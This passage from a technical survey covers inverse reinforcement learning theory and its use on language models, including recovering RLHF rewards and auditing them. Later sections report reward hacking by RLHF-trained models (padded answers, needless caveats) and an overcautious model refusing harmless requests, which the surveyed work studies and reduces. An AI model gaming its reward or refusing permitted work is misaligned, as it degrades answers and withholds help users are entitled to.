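Here V can be any function of the state, while g is zero for the actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. The Q-value of a in s is then V(s) − g(s,a), so no action has a higher Q-value than the expert's. Zhao, Wang and Bai described feasible rewards in terms of these values and gaps in a 2024 paper. The formula depends on the dynamics P and the actions the expert takes in each state, so the observer has to learn both from data.

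Theorists have studied three ways of collecting these data:

- With a generative model, the observer can pick any state and action and draw a sample of the next state. A generative model of the expert likewise gives the expert's action in any state the observer picks.
- With a forward model, the observer has to begin at the starting state and act from there.
- Offline, the observer has only a fixed dataset.

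Metelli and colleagues began with tabular problems and a generative model. In 2023 they proved that estimating the feasible set can require a number of samples of order

H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

and gave an algorithm that needs no more than this order. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the horizon, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure.

With more than a few states, the S in the brackets outweighs the logarithm, so the bound grows with the square of S. One factor of S arises because the observer has to try actions in every state, and the other because the estimated dynamics have to be accurate enough for every possible reward at once. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the observer samples it 10,000 times. If half the states are worth 1 and the rest −1, the estimated value of the action will typically be off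 by about 0.008. But if the states worth 1 are exactly those that came up more often than expected, and the rest are worth −1, the estimate is off by about 0.08, and reducing this error to 0.008 would take 100 times as many samples.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with one known reward, avoids the second factor and needs on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes. Zhao, Wang and Bai ask in their title whether IRL is harder than standard reinforcement learning. By these bounds, IRL needs about 335 times as many episodes for 1,000 states and δ = 0.05. The extra episodes are needed to cover every reward, not to reason backwards from behaviour to reward. Lazzati and colleagues proved that the same bound applies to reward-free exploration, in which a learner explores before receiving a reward and never sees a demonstration.

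### Why linear structure is not enough

A bound that grows with S is no help in a continuous state space, so theorists usually assume some structure. In a linear MDP, every state and action has a known list φ(s,a) of d features, and both the rewards and the dynamics are weighted sums of these features:

r_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_h and P_h(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ_h(s′)

where h counts the steps. The observer does not know the weights θ_h and μ_h. If the features are proportions that add up to 1, for example, every action is a mixture of the same d gambles, each with its own probabilities for the next state. A planner then needs only the average value of each gamble, which is d numbers per step, and every Q-value is a weighted sum of the features. Abbeel and Ng's feature-based rewards did not have this advantage, because the dynamics could still differ arbitrarily from state to state.

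Lazzati and colleagues showed that, with this structure, an observer who already knows the expert's policy in every state can estimate the feasible set using at most on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration, however many states there are. But if the observer has to learn the policy from samples, the number of samples needed still grows at least in proportion to S in the worst case, even if the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

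The proof uses a problem with one decision, two actions and a single feature, which is 1 for action a₁ and 0 for action a₂. The reward is therefore θ for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in every state. If the expert chooses a₁ everywhere, any θ of at least 0 explains its behaviour. If it chooses a₂ in one state and a₁ in the rest, θ must also be at most 0, so only θ = 0 is left. An observer who has checked 999,999 of a million states and found a₁ each time still doesn't know whether the feasible set contains every θ of at least 0 or only θ = 0. Linear structure restricts the rewards and the dynamics, but it doesn't determine which action the expert chooses in the unchecked state.

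Unsuitable features can cause a similar collapse. If no nonzero weights rank the expert's actions at least as high as the alternatives in every state, the only linear reward in the feasible set is zero everywhere.

Lazzati and colleagues looked for a further assumption that would remove the dependence on S. It helps to assume that the expert's chosen actions have similar features in nearby states. Assuming only that nearby states have similar features does not help, because the expert may still choose differently in them. Under the first assumption, the observer needs one sample for each of the small regions that together cover the state space, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of states does.

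Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) point out in *Reward Compatibility* that several broader classes of MDP include linear MDPs as a special case, so their worst case is at least as bad. They also extend the result to experts who fall short of optimal performance by an amount within a known range.

### Grading a reward by the expert's shortfall

In the million-state problem, θ = 1 is not a feasible reward for an expert who chooses a₂ in one state. Yet if every state is equally likely, this expert's average reward is only a millionth below the best possible. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no question of feasibility with a grade. The noncompatibility of a reward r is

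C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r)

where J*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve under r, and J_E(r) is the expert's. The feasible set contains exactly the rewards with a noncompatibility of zero.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes a proposed reward and decides whether its noncompatibility is below a chosen threshold. It works as follows:

1. Explore the environment without a reward, and record enough transitions to plan for any reward later.
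2. For a proposed reward r, estimate J_E(r) by averaging the total reward in the expert's demonstrations.
3. Estimate J*(r) by planning with the recorded transitions.
4. Accept r if the difference between the two estimates is no more than the threshold.

Step 2 no longer requires the expert's action in every state, because states the expert rarely visits hardly affect the average total reward. In the same way, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people are sampled, not on the size of the country. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, estimating the expert's average total for one proposed reward to within ε/2, with a failure probability of δ/2, takes 2H²/ε² × log(4/δ) demonstrations. For H = 10 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 880, whatever the number of states. Testing a thousand proposed rewards takes about 2,300, because the number of demonstrations grows only with the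 logarithm of the number of rewards.

In a linear MDP, CATY-IRL needs on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, ignoring other logarithmic factors, to estimate the noncompatibility of all linear rewards at once. It also needs on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes, the same as when the observer knows the expert's policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is then within ε of the true value. In that case, with a threshold of ε, the algorithm accepts every feasible reward, and any other reward it accepts has a noncompatibility of at most 2ε.

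In tabular problems, grading rewards does not reduce the amount of exploration needed. Lazzati and colleagues proved that any algorithm that grades all rewards needs at least on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes in the worst case, and CATY-IRL matches this bound apart from logarithmic factors. The table shows how the bounds grow for a horizon of ten steps, four actions, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only their growth is meaningful.

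| States | One reward, tabular | All rewards, tabular | All rewards, linear MDP with 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 million | 41 million | 46 million |
| 10,000 | 120 million | 400 billion | 46 million |
| 1,000,000 | 12 billion | 4,000 trillion | 46 million |

With 100 states, the linear structure does not reduce the amount of data needed, partly because its bound contains H⁵ instead of H³. With a million states, it reduces that amount by a factor of almost 100 million. Earlier work by Wagenmaker and colleagues showed that in a linear MDP, preparing for every reward is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning for one reward.

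Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that linear MDPs are too restrictive for many real applications, and they did not test CATY-IRL in experiments. In 2025 they reported that the guarantee extends to other kinds of MDP if there is an efficient method of reward-free exploration and a reasonable number of demonstrations is enough to estimate the expert's total reward under every proposed reward function. They worked out explicit bounds only for tabular and linear problems, so the result does not yet cover the neural rewards used in practice.

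### Wrong rewards that pass the test

A low noncompatibility is weak evidence that a reward is right. In an example from the 2024 paper, a person's true rewards are 1 for a muffin, 0.99 for a cake and −1 for a soup, so she always eats the muffin. A proposed reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup has a noncompatibility of 0.01 and is nearly right. But a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has a noncompatibility of 0.01, and a machine that used it would serve her the soup, which she likes least.

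The grade also depends on the scale of the reward. In the two-state problem, where the expert starts in L and moves to R, suppose the proposed reward is 0.01 in L and 0 in R. The best possible total is 0.1, from staying in L, and the expert's is 0.01, so the noncompatibility is only 0.09, even though the proposed reward is higher in the wrong state. If the true reward is 0 in L and 1 in R, a machine trained on the proposed reward would stay in L and earn nothing, while the expert earns 9. Lazzati and colleagues consider dividing the expert's total by the best possible one, which removes the effect of scale. But adding a constant to every reward, which should make no difference, changes this ratio.

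A stricter threshold cannot solve the problem, because a reward of zero everywhere has a noncompatibility of exactly zero. A reward can be unsafe even if the expert's policy is the only optimal one, because planning in large problems is approximate and may produce a very different policy with almost as high a total under that reward. Lazzati and colleagues give a sufficient condition for using a reward safely: every nearly optimal policy under it visits states and takes actions about as often as the expert does. This guarantees good performance under the true reward in the same environment, as matching occupancy measures does for imitation.

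No algorithm can guarantee a reward that values all policies correctly. If a policy never visits any of the expert's states, feasible rewards can give it a total of 0 or of H, and the demonstrations give no evidence for one over the other. Any single reward that an algorithm returns may therefore misestimate that policy's value by at least H/2, even if the observer knows the dynamics and the expert's policy exactly.

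### Offline data

CATY-IRL has to explore, which may be dangerous in a helicopter or a car. In the offline version, the observer has the expert's demonstrations and a second fixed dataset, which may come from a different policy. Even infinite datasets may not determine the noncompatibility in this setting.

Lazzati and colleagues show this with an example that has two decisions. From the starting state, action a₁ leads to state s₁, but neither dataset includes action a₂. The proposed reward is 1 in the starting state, 0 in s₁ and 1 in another state, s₂. If a₂ also leads to s₁, the expert, who takes a₁, does as well as possible, so the noncompatibility is 0. If a₂ leads to s₂, the expert misses a reward of 1, so the noncompatibility is 1.

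Their offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, therefore computes the lowest and highest noncompatibility over all dynamics that agree with the data. It plans once as if each untried action led to the worst possible next state and once as if it led to the best, and reports a separate result for each case. The number of trajectories it needs in the second dataset is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest state and action that the dataset covers at any step. If the data cover a million such combinations, this probability is at most one in a million. This limits the method to small tabular problems, and Lazzati and colleagues leave an offline version for linear MDPs to future work.

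Using only the expert's data is also a problem if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, because the data then contain no information about what the other actions do. The only rewards certain to be feasible are those that give the expert's action the highest immediate reward in every state it visits. An agent with such a reward would not need to plan. A threshold above zero admits other rewards, but also more wrong ones.

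### The average of the feasible rewards

Someone who needs a policy for a new environment must choose among the feasible rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes the policy that does best on average over a bounded part of the feasible set. Because a policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, this is the best policy for the average reward function, or centroid.

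The average depends on which part of the set one considers. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any data. They instead limit the size of the values and of the gaps in value between actions. Every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be the optimal expert's, at least in the original environment, and the centroid has a simple formula. Apart from scale and an added constant, it is:

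| Model of the expert | Centroid in the states the expert visits |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for the others |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a\|s) minus the log probability of the most frequent action in s |

Computing these rewards requires no planning and no knowledge of the dynamics. If the model of the expert is correct, the optimal policy for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment.

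Transfer is less successful. In the two-state problem, the centroid for an optimal expert gives a reward of 1 for switching in L and for staying in R. If the two actions in L swap effects, an agent with this reward chooses "switch" in L forever and never reaches R. Lazzati and Metelli saw similar behaviour on a 10 by 10 grid where each arrow action now moved the agent in the opposite direction. The agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. The soft-optimal centroid is the log of the policy, and in simulations by van der Laan and colleagues this log correlated only weakly with the true reward.

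Kim and colleagues used a related idea in 2026 to choose one reward from the feasible set of several imperfect demonstrators. Their recovery theorems take as given how often each demonstrator visits each state and action, so they do not show how many demonstrations a large problem requires.

Lazzati and Metelli do give such a bound for centroids. For an optimal expert with a deterministic policy, log(n/δ)/p demonstrations are enough to find the centroid exactly, where n is the number of states the expert visits and p is the probability that a demonstration includes the rarest of them. With n = 1,000, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,000 demonstrations. But the theorem requires each demonstration to have at least as many steps as there are states (S), so the total number of recorded steps grows at least in proportion to S.

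## Recovering the rewards of language models

Developers usually train a chatbot's language model first to predict text and then to imitate good answers. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model exploits flaws in the reward model, for example by padding its answers because longer ones score better.

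Several research groups have looked for such habits by applying IRL to a trained model's answers. They can check their results more directly than they could with a taxi driver, because they can choose a reward, train a model on it and see whether IRL recovers that reward.

### Text generation as a Markov decision process

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt and everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics append that token to the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens, so no method can enumerate them. Road networks also have deterministic dynamics, but many routes share a road, so a planner can compute that road's value once for all of them. A planner can't do this for text, because only one sequence of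 tokens leads to each text.

Some of the usual difficulties disappear with language models. The observer knows the dynamics exactly, even for tokens the model never chooses, and can sample as many answers to any prompt as the computing budget allows. If the model's weights are public, the observer can also compute the probability of every token instead of estimating it from the model's choices.

These probabilities still leave the reward ambiguous. For a soft-optimal model with a weight of 1 on entropy and no discounting, the formula for the rewards that fit a policy becomes

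r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

because the next text s′ is certain. When we add up the rewards of all the tokens in an answer, the values in between cancel. If V is zero at the end, the total is the log probability of the answer plus V(prompt). Behaviour therefore determines the total reward of each answer up to a constant for each prompt, but it does not show how the total divides among the tokens. A model that receives its whole reward at the end of a correct proof behaves just like one that receives it in instalments, as long as every possible answer earns the same total.

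Most attempts to recover a reward compare the trained model with an earlier version of itself. As Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, explain, RLHF normally maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model π₀, which keeps the new model π from drifting too far. The best solution gives answer y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

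and rearranging this gives

R(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Suppose β is 0.1, and RLHF makes one answer four times as likely while leaving another unchanged. The first answer's reward is then higher by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities from before and after RLHF can compute this without training anything. However, the formula assumes that RLHF found the exact optimum, and it gives a number for each answer without showing which qualities of the answer led to it. Many observers also can't use the formula because they have only the answers, not the probabilities.

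### Using IRL to train language models

IRL can also serve as a training method. Beigi and colleagues cite *Imitating language via scalable inverse reinforcement learning* (2024), by Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues, as an example.

Wu and colleagues want to reward individual tokens in a model's reasoning, using only an expert's written solutions. Maximum-entropy IRL would need the normalising constant Z, a sum over all possible texts, so they use guided cost learning instead, with the language model's own solutions as samples.

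The importance weights can become very uneven for long texts. If two 100-token solutions differ by 0.1 in log weight per token, their weights differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a single solution can dominate the average. Wu and colleagues calculate with logarithms, which avoids numerical errors but does not remove this imbalance.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, models with about three and four billion parameters. On seven tests of mathematics and programming, they report better results than earlier methods that reward reasoning steps. Those scores measure how well the models solve problems, so they are not evidence that the learned reward matches the one that shaped the expert. The algorithm also checks whether the model's final answers are correct, so its reward does not come from the demonstrations alone.

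### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a known reward from two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used RLHF to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. Their IRL method, which adapts the margin idea of Abbeel and Ng, trains a reward to score harmless text higher than toxic text. The toxic text represents the model before RLHF, and the harmless text represents it afterwards. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's internal representation of the text, and training the reward doesn't change that representation.

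They tested the recovered rewards on 500 sentences, half of them toxic. The abstract gives an accuracy of up to 85% in predicting human preferences, while the results section gives 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. In an appendix, the smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the harmless sentences but only half of the toxic ones, an accuracy of about 75%.

This test is weak evidence about what the language models had learned to pursue. The training pool contained 750 toxic and 750 harmless sentences, which Joselowitz and colleagues treat as perfect demonstrations. Any network that learns to separate such sentences is a toxicity classifier and should do well on similar ones. When they used demonstrations from a model whose toxicity RLHF had barely changed, the recovered 70-million-parameter reward was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

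Individual scores from the recovered rewards match the known reward to varying degrees. In one example, removing an insult from a message that told someone to stop editing a web page raised the known reward by 2.85, the larger model's recovered reward by 6.47 and the smaller model's by only 0.02.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The size of a reward matters in RLHF even when the ranking of answers doesn't change, because a larger reward can outweigh a larger penalty for drifting from the original model.

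Finally, they trained the original models again on the recovered rewards. The table shows the probability of a toxic continuation on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings, averaged over 15 runs for the trained models.

| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF with the known reward | RLHF with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

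For the smaller model, the recovered reward reproduced the effect of the known one. The larger model is a poor test because even the known reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

### A Bayesian audit

Some of the same researchers later replaced the single reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). The paper simplifies the MDP to a single step in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. This removes the need to plan or to divide the reward among tokens, but the method cannot be used to study decisions within an answer.

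The reward is again a weighted sum of fixed features, this time with a normal prior on each weight. For every prompt, the method compares an answer from the RLHF model with one from the original model. It treats the RLHF model's answer as the better one and computes the likelihood of that preference as T-REX does for ranked demonstrations. It then approximates the posterior over the weights with variational inference. The data arrive in five rounds, and the posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next.

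Bou and colleagues tested models with 70 million to eight billion parameters, mostly on continuations of about 20 tokens. The recovered reward separated toxic from harmless text better in larger models, with a gap between the average scores of 1.3 standard deviations for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. A second test used a reward for helpfulness, which is harder to define. The recovered reward picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time with the smaller Llama model and 72.9% with the larger.

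The posterior narrowed over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues interpret as a reduction in ambiguity. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, a measure of its volume, was −196 with one round and −897 with all five. That change is spread over 2,048 weights, one for each number in the model's internal representation, so each weight's standard deviation was only about 16% smaller on average. A posterior also tends to narrow as data accumulate, even when no reward of the assumed form describes the model.

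They also found that uncertainty about the reward rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.99. An auditor could use this to spot unfamiliar texts, though a linear reward produces much of the correlation automatically, because uncertainty about the weights has a larger effect on the reward when the features take extreme values.

The most informative result came from retraining the language model on the recovered rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive fragments and breaking off abruptly. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as harmless as a model trained on the known reward. The first-round and five-round rewards had similar accuracy on existing text, so an auditor who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. Retraining used only the average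 of the posterior, so the posterior's narrower spread in later rounds cannot itself have prevented the reward hacking. The extra data must have improved the average too.

### Looking for reward hacking in the recovered reward

The method in *IR³* uses a neural reward and avoids the normalising constant in a different way. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the RLHF model and four from the original model, and trains the reward network to pick out the RLHF model's answer. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that answer i is the right one is proportional to π(yᵢ|x)/π₀(yᵢ|x). In the formula for RLHF, this ratio is exp(R/β)/Z(x). All five answers share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and if the reward network absorbs β into its scale,

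P(answer i came from the RLHF model) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ)

where the sum runs over the five answers. If the network gives the correct answer a reward of 2 and the others 0, this probability is 65%, compared with 20% for a guess. As in the token-level problem, the reward remains free by a constant for each prompt.

Beigi and colleagues used RLHF to train Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models, then tried to recover the rewards. They used comparisons from 50,000 prompts and a reward network with 98 million parameters. They then trained the original Llama model on each recovered reward and used GPT-4 to choose between its answers and those of the first RLHF model. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 favored neither model overall.

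| Known reward model | Rank correlation with recovered reward | Agreement on which of two answers is better | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

This is stronger evidence of reward recovery than a toxicity test provides, because it compares the recovered reward directly with five training rewards. The recovery is incomplete, since the two rewards disagree on about one pair in seven.

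Retraining also reproduced the RLHF model less completely than the win rates suggest. In one comparison, the original model scored 2.15 on the known reward, the RLHF model 4.55 and the retrained model 4.41. But the retrained model's divergence from the RLHF model was about half that of the original model, 0.024 compared with 0.046, so it earned nearly the same reward while writing noticeably different text. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without learning a separate reward, reproduced the RLHF model slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% compared with 48.1%, so, as with GAIL, reproducing behaviour did not require an explicit reward.

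Beigi and colleagues recover a separate reward so that they can examine it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the reward network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The total reward then becomes a sum of contributions from individual features. To find signs of hacking, they collect bad answers that score highly and look for features whose contributions to the rewards of those answers are at least two standard deviations above normal.

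In a model biased towards long answers, this method found 22 suspicious features, which rewarded habits such as restating points, adding unnecessary caveats and padding lists. In an overcautious model, it found 19 features related to refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The combined contribution of the suspicious features distinguished hacked answers from normal ones with scores of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Training the overcautious model to avoid its suspicious features lowered its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly increased its refusals of dangerous ones.

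Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnosis needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. The method can then find which features produce it, but it may miss a kind of hacking nobody has suspected.

Another limit of comparing two versions of a model is that the recovered reward explains only what changed between them, so it leaves out any preference they share. It may also represent an accidental side effect of training as something the model pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small maze agents to seek one object and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage often survived the second. If language models behave similarly, a perfect reconstruction of the last training reward would still omit some of their goals.

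### Do language model agents have a reward to recover?

IRL studies of chatbots recover a reward for the text itself. A language model can also act as an agent in an environment, where the states might be positions on a map and the actions might be moves between them. There can then be few states, and it becomes easier to test the assumption that the agent acts on a reward.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that the usual IRL assumptions hold for language model agents. They cite Amin and Singh's result that an observer who can choose the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. That result requires the agent to be optimal and to generalise perfectly to new environments, and they think a language model is unlikely to meet these requirements.

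In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters, received text maps of grids and had to reach a goal square. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the maps made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental details of the layout.

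When a map contained a key but no door to unlock, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. On maps with two equally short routes to the goal, one of them passing a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. An IRL method could explain this with a small reward for keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether such a tendency is a preference or a mistake.

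They also trained a classifier to reconstruct the agent's map from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some of this agreement could be coincidence, since more than one of the four moves is often optimal. But if the reconstructed maps are roughly right, an observer who assumes the agent knows the real map would attribute many moves to the agent's reward that were actually caused by its false beliefs.

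In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) applied IRL to the same model. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid with only 142 possible states. They assumed that the probability of a move is proportional to the exponential of the value of the state it leads to, and fitted those values to 3,194 decisions, using the model's internal activity as features. Like the methods based on Q-values, this skips planning, but a reward would still have to be computed from the fitted values.

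The fitted values predicted 45.2% of the agent's moves in new states. When the agent had to answer without reasoning first, the values predicted only 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. In a separate test on a grid with four rooms, they predicted 45.4%. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the agent's moves with optimal ones and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The method could therefore represent a clear goal, but the agent's moves did not fit one nearly as well. Okcu and colleagues do not claim to have recovered the agent's true values.

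Two other observations may help explain the poor fit. In three cases the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked. The agent's choices also depended heavily on its written reasoning. When Okcu and colleagues combined the map from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had originally led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that map. The token-level MDP includes this reasoning in the state, but a description of the grid leaves it out, and adding it would bring back the enormous state space.

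### Rewards written as code

A language model can also act as the observer. In Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a language model reads an expert's demonstrations and writes reward functions as Python programs, which people can inspect and correct. The search works as follows:

1. The language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes an initial set of reward programs.
2. The method scores each program by how well it separates the expert's states from other states, using the discriminator from adversarial IRL.
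3. It picks programs at random, favouring those with high scores, and shows each to the language model along with states that it scored badly. The language model writes a revised version.
4. It keeps the best programs and repeats steps 2 and 3.
5. If necessary, it trains an agent on the best reward, adds the agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples and resumes the search.

Step 3 replaces gradient descent, which cannot adjust a program's text. The language model's general knowledge also works like a prior, making sensible programs more likely than strange ones that fit the same demonstrations.

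Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of simple tasks in grids with doors, keys and other objects. With eight expert demonstrations per task, its rewards perfectly separated the expert's final states from the other examples. On a level that required opening two doors, new agents trained on GRACE's reward and on the true reward both succeeded every time, while GAIL succeeded 37% of the time with 2,000 demonstrations. An agent trained on a single GRACE reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL.

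The design of this test made the goal easier to find. BabyAI episodes end when the agent succeeds, so Sapora and colleagues labelled only the last state of each expert demonstration as a positive example. The language model may also have seen public code for the standard levels. To check for this, the researchers invented three new levels and included two in their main results. On one, GRACE and the true reward both led to success 9% of the time. On the other, GRACE reached 35% and the true reward 79%.

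They also tested the methods on four simulated robots. The table shows the average scores of agents trained on each reward. GPT-4o wrote the programs for GRACE, while GAIL and adversarial IRL received 200 demonstrations.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE | GAIL | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
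| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE used about 2,000 calls to the language model for each robot. Compared with the other methods, it did worst on the humanoid, which has the most state variables. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers, and they expect neural networks to remain better for inputs such as pixels.

The third test used a phone's clock app, with eight to 12 demonstrations for each of three tasks. GRACE separated these demonstrations perfectly from the negative examples, which came from other apps, so a program that only recognised the clock app could have passed. Training an agent on the rewards was a harder test, because the agent had to complete tasks such as setting a timer.

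A reward that people can read may still differ from the expert's. On the level with two doors, GRACE's first reward identified success correctly but gave so little guidance that the agent got stuck. Sapora and colleagues then prompted the language model to add rewards for partial progress, and the agent learned quickly. These additions need not follow the formula for potential shaping, so they could change which policy is best. Someone reading the program may be able to find and remove a term that does this, which is much harder with a neural network.
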